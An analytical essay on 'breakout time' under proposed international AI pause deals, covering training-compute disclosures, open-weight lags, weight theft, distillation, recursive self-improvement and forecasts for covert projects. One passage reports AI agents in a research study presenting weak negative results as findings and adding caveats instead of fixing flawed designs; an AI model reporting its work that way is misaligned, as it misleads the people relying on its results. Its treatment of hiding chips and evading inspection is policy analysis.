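In early December 2026, outsiders got a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute against a company's own figures. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in capability, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes post-training. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, added that some took considerably fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

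A run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 chips takes 290 days, as does a run of 10²⁷ on 100,000. So a covert project at the limit of what inspectors could prevent, according to *Is a pause enforceable*, could have trained most of this year's Claude models in under ten months. But it would have needed Anthropic's methods, and Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors. It would also have needed compute for the experiments that produced those methods, which the ten-month figure doesn't include. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

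Nesov's revisions show how far off an informed outsider could be. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the work of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the number of chips. He also noted that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He guessed that the larger Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but that a company using the methods of late 2026 could match it with about 10²⁶.

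A rival that counts chips from outside but overestimates the computation each training run needs will also overestimate breakout time. Suppose it sees 30,000 chips and believes the dangerous model requires 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which gives it 290 days. If the program's methods need only a third of that computation, the rival has 96 days, and no satellite image would reveal the mistake. The disclosure immediately shortened such estimates, although nobody had installed more chips.

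backslashN opened the forum discussion by worrying that the disclosure was very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One of these is Plan A, a proposed pause that would make new training methods public on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. He is right that the compute needed for today's models does not determine how much those capabilities would need. But the disclosure weakens the case for relying on chip counts, because it shows that a company can advance the frontier with smaller training runs than outsiders thought necessary.

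Epoch AI's trends page, last updated a month before the disclosure, describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". This may contradict Kaplan less than it seems to, since Epoch AI looked at the whole industry since 2020 and Kaplan looked at recent Claude models. Taken at face value, fivefold yearly growth in compute and a sixfold gain in efficiency contribute about equally to progress.

Companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish accepts that publishing it disadvantages Anthropic. A foreign government also cannot check the number. Inspectors could check Iran's declarations using seals, cameras and scales, but there is only Anthropic's word for its statement. The statement is probably sincere, because it strengthens the case for regulating more of Anthropic's own models. McCandlish said the company now recommends that rules for large developers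 start at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶.

### Can a rival measure the model instead?

If outsiders can learn too little from chip counts, a program could let them see how good its models are. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies set common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss looks a little like an enrichment level, because it is a single number that changes steadily as a program advances.

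Post-training makes loss a poor guide to capability. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, without a matching jump in capability.

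A program could therefore get much closer to the threshold while its loss stayed the same. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that can create its own safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model with checks on whether it can evade monitoring and how much of the company's research is already done by AI. That is a more sensible basis for a limit, but it doesn't provide the single number that made loss attractive for a breakout calculation.

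### Starting from someone else's model

The formula gives the time needed to train a model from scratch. A program that can copy a finished model skips that training, using almost no resources.

*Open-weight models* are the simplest case, because anyone can download them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

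Other measurements give longer lags:

| What the measurement compares | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | About 3 months |
| Average since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index | 4 months |
| Hacking ability (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Tests with public questions, an earlier study | 4–6 months |
| Tests with private questions, the same study | 8–10 months |

The second row comes from Epoch AI and the third from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The last two come from *How far behind are open models?*, which compared open and closed models on 17 tests. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or not, so the lag on private tests is probably more accurate. A breakout estimate should also use the lag for the capability the rival fears, and three months is too short if that capability is hacking.

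All these studies compare open-weight models with the closed models they could test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models could lag further behind the true frontier than the studies found.

The September proposal assumed a lag of six to eight months. If the lag is three months, deleting the best models would leave a breakout time of 15 to 27 months instead of 18 to 32. Publishing one strong model could therefore shorten breakout time by months for every program in the world.

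Theft can move the starting point further ahead, since a thief may get a model that its developer has never released. Nesov guessed that an Opus 4 model uses about 450 billion weights at a time, and his calculation assumes that this is an eighth of the total. At one byte each, the full 3.6 trillion weights would take up 3.6 terabytes, which fits on a single storage drive. The thief could immediately run the model and train it further, but to build the next model from scratch, they would also have to steal or work out the methods that produced this one.

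Stealing model weights may shorten a country's breakout time by months, but a rival cannot see from outside whether a theft has happened. Even the company that lost the weights may not know they were stolen. Chips are easier to detect because they have to be bought, housed and cooled.

*Distillation*, or training on a stronger model's answers, requires no break-in. The student gains some of the abilities that the teacher's developer used compute to produce, so the operations in the student's own training run understate the total compute behind it. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left distilled models out when they estimated the sixfold rate.

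How much Chinese companies have relied on distillation is disputed. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, writes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 cut the lag behind American models from over a year to about four months. American companies then strengthened their defenses against distillation, and after two quiet months for Chinese AI, critics concluded that Chinese companies had depended on copying. Moonshot says that K3 improved because of its own changes to the model's design. 佘 considers K3.1 Pro, released in October with the defenses in place, a direct counterexample to the critics' conclusion.

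It does refute the claim that Chinese progress comes entirely from distillation, but distillation may still have contributed, because Moonshot could have trained on answers collected before the defenses tightened, and no defense blocks every account. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in November the American government and AI companies acted against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation all at once, and depicts the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. If these measures work, they will lengthen the breakout time of Chinese programs that still need American chips and answers, though those programs will keep the answers they have already collected.

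## What changes when AI systems do the research?

When AI systems do the research, a program's speed depends on how good its models already are. A better model writes code faster and chooses better experiments, so the program can build the next model sooner. Researchers call this feedback *recursive self-improvement*. It could shorten breakout time a little or a great deal, depending on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next.

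### Three simple laws

Suppose a program is at level 1, the threshold is level 10, and the program is now advancing one level a year. The level, A, could be the program's algorithmic efficiency, for example.

If AI doesn't help with the research, the speed stays constant (dA/dt = 1). The program needs nine years, and when it has covered half the distance, it still has four and a half years to go.

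If a program's speed is proportional to its level (dA/dt = A), it moves five times as fast at level 5 as at level 1. The time from level A to the threshold at level 10 is ln(10/A) years, which is 2.3 years from level 1 but only 0.69 years from level 5.

If speed grows with the square of the level (dA/dt = A²), the program moves 25 times as fast at level 5 as at level 1. Reaching level 10 from level A takes 1/A − 1/10 years, which is 0.9 years from level 1 and 0.1 years, or about five weeks, from level 5.

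| Law | Time from level 1 | Time from level 5 | Level at which four months remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = 1 | 9 years | 5 years | 9.7 |
| dA/dt = A | 2.3 years | 0.69 years | 7.2 |
| dA/dt = A² | 0.9 years | 0.1 years | 2.3 |

Suppose a rival needs four months to organise an effective response. At constant speed, the program is four months from the threshold at level 9.7, when it is obviously close. With dA/dt = A², it is four months away at level 2.3, after covering only a seventh of the distance. The rival would have to start responding by then, even though any test of the program's capability would still place it far from the threshold.

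Measuring the program's speed is of limited help. At level 1 all three programs move equally fast, so a rival that extends the current trend expects nine years in every case, which is ten times too long for the fastest one. When that program reaches level 5, the same method gives a much better estimate, ten weeks instead of the true five, but by then the rival has hardly any time left to use it.

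Feedback can also be too weak to sustain exponential growth. With dA/dt = √A, the program would need 4.3 years to reach level 10 from level 1, and 1.9 years from level 5. AI would be speeding up the work, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

No real program could follow dA/dt = A² for long, because the formula gives an infinite level after one year. Something would run short before then, and much of the debate is about what and how soon.

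### Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them?

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that AI progress could speed up greatly without new chips. They consider AI systems that could handle the whole development cycle, from forming a question to testing a new model. Such systems would face diminishing returns, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. From past data, they conclude that the feedback from AI improving AI could be strong enough to overcome this. They call the result a *software intelligence explosion*.

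Whether progress speeds up when AI does the research depends on the return to research, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency also doubles research effort, because the same chips now do twice as much work. If the return is above 1, each doubling then comes sooner than the last. If it is 1, doublings come at regular intervals, and if it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

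A follow-up to that work guessed that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. In the milder case, a program that seemed three years from the threshold at the recent pace would have a breakout time of under a year.

So far AI does only part of the research, so a rival also needs to know how much each gain in capability raises research productivity today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, by the paper's figures. For progress to accelerate with no additional people or chips, a 4.5-point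 gain would have to roughly double research productivity, which means raising it by about 15% per point. The paper estimates the actual increase at about 9% per point, based on what engineers report about AI's help. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by only about half.

By this estimate, the feedback is real but can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself. But the 9% figure is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

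They also describe how an acceleration could start and then stall. Suppose two steps of training each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, the total cost only halves. A rival might see a sudden jump in efficiency and expect many more, even though the program had already used up the easy gains.

### Could a shortage of chips hold back AI researchers?

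Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and that nearly all the rest went to experiments. If a company suddenly had a million AI systems doing research but no additional chips, most of those systems would be waiting for compute to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily research labor can replace compute. Replacement is fairly easy in Tadepalli's formula, where research speed is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, a program with a thousand times as much research labor and the same chips would work 45 times as fast.

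The second formula, speed = 1 ÷ (0.55/labor + 0.45/compute), with labor and compute both equal to 1 today, makes it hard for either to replace the other. Increasing labor alone a thousandfold raises speed only 2.2 times. But the two formulas give similar results when labor doubles, with speed rising 1.46 times under the first and 1.38 times under the second. Data from companies that have made only modest changes therefore can't easily show how a fully automated laboratory would behave.

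In 2025 Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of labor and compute to try to estimate how easily each can substitute for the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies randomly vary how much labor and compute their research teams get, then compare the results. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

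People who expect a software intelligence explosion answer that better algorithms have also reduced the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time. AI could also get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments well, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't have to run the experiment.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. It used eight AI research problems on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The problems were kept secret so that no model could learn the answers in advance. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, so a model could not score well just by programming well. Each run could use one H100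 for up to 40 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding model under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to needing about 17 hours on the chip to get as far as the best expert got in 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after previously doubling every 14 months.

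Newer models reach a good answer much sooner, but the quality of their best answer after 40 hours has risen much more slowly. Measured against the experts' results and ignoring how much compute each model used, that quality doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

For breakout time, efficiency may matter more than the quality of the final answer. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, a program with a fixed number of chips would get 16 times as much out of its experiments after a year. By Tadepalli's formula, research would then be about 3.5 times as fast. This is only an illustration, because each TasteVal run used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, whereas a leading company runs many large experiments at once.

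The TasteVal problems also had quick, clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts had worked with scores available.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 solutions that models submitted for originality and found no component that was new to the literature. Most solutions either tuned a known method or combined several. But the human experts didn't invent anything new either, so the problems may not have required it.

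With these results added to Cunningham and colleagues' model, a fully automated laboratory could sustain its own acceleration across most of the plausible range. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the acceleration sustains itself only under optimistic assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Estimates from around 2024 put salaries at about a third of development costs and experiments well above 30%, so the acceleration would not have been self-sustaining at those proportions.

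### Answering open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task than TasteVal's. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an AI agent with six days, $3,000 in model credits, and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

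The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, close to the original authors' ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half their model credits unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it.

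Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with a different model and different software and found nearly all the same weaknesses.

Both rejected papers came from Claude Opus 4.8, which was 84% as efficient as the best human experts on TasteVal. So a model can be nearly as good as an expert at improving a given score and still be poor at deciding what would answer an open question. Opus 5.5 is almost three times as efficient as Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, but that is weak evidence that it would write a better paper.

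Choosing which problem to work on may be harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves.

A state trying to break out might not need AI that is good at every part of research. Its own scientists could choose the problems and leave the experiments to AI. The tests of AI on open-ended research are therefore better evidence against full automation than against a large speed-up.

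### What AI companies report

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was handing over a growing share of AI development to AI, though it had not yet reached full recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, and that the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

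Producing eight times as much code does not necessarily make research eight times as fast. If programming took up half of a research project and became eight times as fast, the whole project would go about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Some of the additional code may also be of little use.

OpenAI has written of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in its systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks, but they found no mention of this in the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model's abilities and risks. Google has been more reserved, and FutureSearch reports that its document on Gemini 4 Argon lists the thresholds for automated AI research as not reached.

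Many of these accounts rely on what staff believe about their own productivity, which is hard to check. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated the benefit. A controlled trial would be better evidence, but METR (2026) found that developers increasingly refused to join one because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people AI probably helped most.

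METR then tried to measure the speed-up from inside a company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The assessment was the basis for AP's report that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models in the analysis lowered this to 1.4. METR guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident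 that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

The index rises by equal steps when efficiency multiplies by equal factors, so dA/dt = A would produce a steady rise. A rise that becomes nearly twice as steep is faster than that. But the arrival of good coding agents could have caused a single jump in the growth rate, followed by steady growth. One year of data is too little to tell such a jump from the start of a continuing acceleration.

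According to Globaia, METR also found that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Research has begun to accelerate well before full automation. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that possibility. A breakout standard that treated only fully automated research as dangerous would let a program become much faster while still complying.

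### What could an outside observer measure?

Public test scores are the easiest evidence to collect, but they don't show why progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that in April 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, so automated research was probably not the main cause.

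Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looks for indirect signs of acceleration in AI companies' revenue and the price of compute. If algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips grows slowly, each chip becomes more useful and its price should rise. But the price would also rise if more customers wanted to use AI, so a rival could not infer much from the price alone.

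Companies could publish more direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI researchers. That figure would be especially valuable to a rival, because a program that was automating its research would probably need more and more chips to run them. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI can do each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. Repeating these ratings over time could show automation spreading from programming to choosing problems.

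None of this solves the problem of unreleased models, which a company can use to speed up its research for months before the public can test them. Suppose a program follows dA/dt = A² and releases each model three months after it starts using it. Outsiders test the latest release and find it at level 2.5, from which the program would need 3.6 months to reach level 10. Inside the company, the program is already at level 6.7 and will reach level 10 in 18 days. At a constant speed of one level per year, the same delay would hide only a quarter of a level.

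A company's public statements can disclose less than it knows. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

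METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models, but it had far better access than a foreign government could normally expect. Even with that access, it would not have been surprised by a speed-up of either 1.3 or 3 times. A program that was 24 months from the threshold at the old pace would be about 18 months away with the smaller speed-up and eight with the larger, even without further acceleration.

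Outsiders know even less, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did so because the material could help other AI developers move faster. Those developers include foreign rivals, so the details that would let a rival check the estimate might also help it catch up.

In a breakout, a program would have little reason to release new models. Public scores would then stay at the level of its last release while its research continued to speed up.

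## How far apart are existing estimates, and how large is the error?

Published estimates of how long an AI program would need to reach a dangerous capability run from about two weeks to more than a decade. Most of that spread comes from different assumptions about how many chips the program has, so the estimates contradict each other less than they seem to. But each could easily be wrong by a factor of three, which is a serious problem for a standard meant to guarantee a year of warning.

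### Plan A's covert project

The fullest estimate is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The scenario describes, year by year, how the United States and China could agree to slow AI down, delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it.

The deal depends on finding the chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the two governments would do this. They first take joint control of new chips, which is manageable because only a few companies design or make them. They then look for existing chips, most of which are in data centers too large to hide, and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. Finally, each country moves its chips to sites the other can inspect. The AI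 Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips.

The missing 1.5% is best read as a share of the world's AI chips. Alexander applies the percentage to all existing chips in one place and to China's chips in another, but the group's own analysis gives the amount China could hide as a share of the world total. If China began preparing a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving Washington clear evidence of cheating.

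The answer changes more than tenfold depending on whether the 1.5% applies to the world's chips or to China's. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 1.5% of those would be 3 million. China owns about 8% of the total before the deal, and 1.5% of its share would be only 240,000.

The scenario's section on a Chinese covert project uses a different figure, about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's stock. The deal takes full effect in early 2030. The covert project matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in about 2043 and reaches superintelligence in about 2044, about 14 years after it started.

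The program takes so long mainly because it has so few chips. The group's best guess is that a program with a tenth of the research compute would take six times as long to go through the last, self-accelerating stage of AI development, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

A rough calculation shows how this rule can produce a delay of 14 years. If an open program with 15 million chips would need one year, the covert project, with a thirtieth as many chips, would need 6^1.48, or about 14 years, because a thirtieth is about 1.48 tenfold cuts. Fifteen million is 15% of the chips doing AI research in the scenario, which is a believable share for a leading company, and using it makes the result match the scenario's dates. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of hidden chips and for both ends of the group's range.

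| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Years at 3.5× slower per tenfold cut | Years at 6× | Years at 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 29 | 49 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 6 | 14 | 22 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 3.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

The third row matters most because 1.5 million was the group's median estimate of what China could hide, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project. By this arithmetic, such a project would need about six years, and one at the top of the group's range would need less than four. Alexander writes that a project using the hidden 1.5% would take "somewhere north of a decade", but the number of chips alone does not account for that long a delay. The rest of the delay in the full analysis presumably comes from other obstacles, such as denying the project the best training methods.

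### Can one year of work take fourteen?

Soon after publication, a reader objected that the estimate made no sense. In the scenario's open race, superintelligence arrives in 2031, about a year after the pause would have begun. The group's announcement gives 2030 for a world without the deal, which would make the gap shorter. The reader asked why a covert project should need more than ten years to do one year of work, especially since Plan A makes nearly all AI research public. The reader also thought China would insist on having models as good as the American ones, so the project would have only the final part of the work left.

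The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it. Plan A also steers companies toward improving their models with bigger training runs instead of better methods because, according to the group's *Plan A* follow-up, methods spread to covert projects but chips do not. The group added that inspectors would very likely detect a project of this size, and that by 2040 lie detectors and new auditing tools would let them rule out such a project.

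This answers the complaint about "one year of work" well. The open program spends that year running experiments and training on millions of chips, and a small project can't replace those just by reading other people's papers.

It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the starting point. Under Plan A, the legal AI systems reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and stay there for years. A covert project that stole one in 2036 would have a system it could not build itself until 2043. In the scenario, it would then need only about another year to reach superintelligence. The group accepts that Plan A depends partly on the two sides eventually agreeing on whether anyone can steal weights, and it wants better ways to limit what a covert project could gain by distillation.

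Another reader argued that better methods could undermine the estimate. The reader put the computing power of a human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. A project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would then have the raw computing power of more than a million brains. If researchers found a way to use chips as efficiently as the brain uses neurons, the hidden stock would be more than enough. The group answered that Plan A heavily limits progress in methods for this reason. But the group's estimate then depends on the limit that is hardest to enforce, because one researcher can pass on a method in a conversation.

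The group acknowledges in its follow-up that many people on the team "had different intuitions" about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. It has also revised its general model of AI progress, partly because of the work on Plan A. The new version takes into account that a company must train a new model before it can benefit from most better methods. This rules out some of the fastest scenarios, so the shortest breakout estimates should lengthen.

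### Why estimates for full-sized programs are shorter

Estimates for programs that use all their chips are far shorter. The table sets some of them beside the covert project.

| Estimate | Program | Starts from | Threshold | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 proposal | Leading company | Models of September 2026 | AI that improves itself without people | 1–2 years |
| Kokotajlo | Leading company | July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 2.5 years |
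| Plan A, open race | Leading company | Early 2030 | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
| Plan A, covert project | 500,000 H100-equivalents | Early 2030 | Superintelligence | About 14 years |
| Forethought, deal collapses in 2033 | Program with all its chips | 2033 | Superintelligence | About 2 weeks |

The first row comes from *AI breakout time* (2026), which proposed a pause with a breakout time of two to three years. The second comes from a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his median date for full automation was the end of 2028.

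Resources account for nearly all of the gap between the covert project and the first three rows. Within Plan A, the open race and the covert project start at the same time and aim at the same threshold, but the covert project takes 14 years instead of one solely because it has fewer chips. The estimates in the first three rows differ by a factor of only about two and a half, even though they use different starting points and thresholds. Plan A's open race starts more than three years later than the other two, which shortens the time, but it must reach a more advanced threshold, which lengthens it.

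The last row applies the same reasoning about chips in the other direction. Under Plan A, the world keeps building data centers while it holds AI capability down. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and assumes that each tenfold increase makes the final acceleration about five times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Anyone breaking the deal could also immediately start using training methods that companies had published but the rules forbade.

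A single day is hard to believe, because training a new model takes time however many chips there are. The two-week figure also comes from extending a rough rule well beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested it. Still, quoting one number for an agreement can mislead, because by these estimates the same deal could keep a covert project more than ten years from superintelligence and leave an open breakout a few weeks away.

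The choice of threshold makes little difference for the covert project, whose estimate would fall from 14 years to 13 if the rival feared AI at the level of top human experts instead of superintelligence. The difference could be much larger for other pairs of thresholds. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the time between AI that can handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly outclasses the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that it is less than one year, a 50% chance that it is less than four, and a 75% chance that it is less than ten. If one government used the first threshold and another used the second, their estimates might differ by months or by more than a decade.

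### How far the forecasts move

Even when the threshold stays the same, a small change in assumptions can move a forecast by years. Whitfill and colleagues studied what would happen if AI companies' compute grew more slowly. They measured progress by *time horizon*, METR's term for the length of tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at a steady rate. In their model, if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would take 14 months to double.

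One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. If the AI must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress toward it comes after compute growth slows.

Their model ties progress to compute, so it rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Their equations imply that a covert project with a fixed stock of chips would progress more and more slowly, so it might take far longer than Plan A's 14 years. A model in which AI researchers can largely make up for missing chips would give a much shorter time. Neither model's error range accounts for the possibility that the other model is right, so a published range usually understates the true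 uncertainty.

Forecasts also change quickly with new evidence. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a leading company will have an *automated coder*, meaning AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In early April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had published the earlier dates about three months before. Kokotajlo's estimate of the remaining time fell from almost four years to just over two, and only three months of that drop came from the passage of time.

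The group had looked at three new models and METR's updated measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

Such modest changes can shift a forecast by many months. In a simplified example where the time horizon must double ten more times, cutting each doubling from 5.5 months to four saves 15 months. Reducing the target horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, saving another six months. Together these changes take 21 months off a forecast of 55. When a reader asked why Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed, the AI Futures Project first mentioned the half-month difference between their doubling times.

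The forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In July 2025, Lifland's median forecast for AI at the level of top human experts was 2033. It moved to 2035 in January 2026, then about a year and a half earlier in April. If a breakout standard had been based on his median, the permitted number of chips might have risen in January and fallen in April, even though no program had broken any rule.

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which came out after Plan A, moved the dates only slightly earlier. It added two ways to predict when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes their software engineers. The group prefers the coding uplift method. The simplest version of that method assumes that the uplift minus one, the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles at a steady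 rate until the uplift reaches the level of an automated coder.

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The added part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The result depends heavily on how much AI helps programmers now, and the evidence on that is poor:

| Coding uplift today | Basis | Time to an uplift of 20 |
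|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study that probably understated the benefit | 3.7 years |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 1.8 years |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 1.1 years |

METR's low figure and Anthropic's survey both measure present-day programmers, but the forecasts based on them differ by more than a factor of three. Kokotajlo treats METR's figure as roughly a lower bound and suspects Anthropic's employees overestimate the benefit, so he would consider both ends of the table unlikely.

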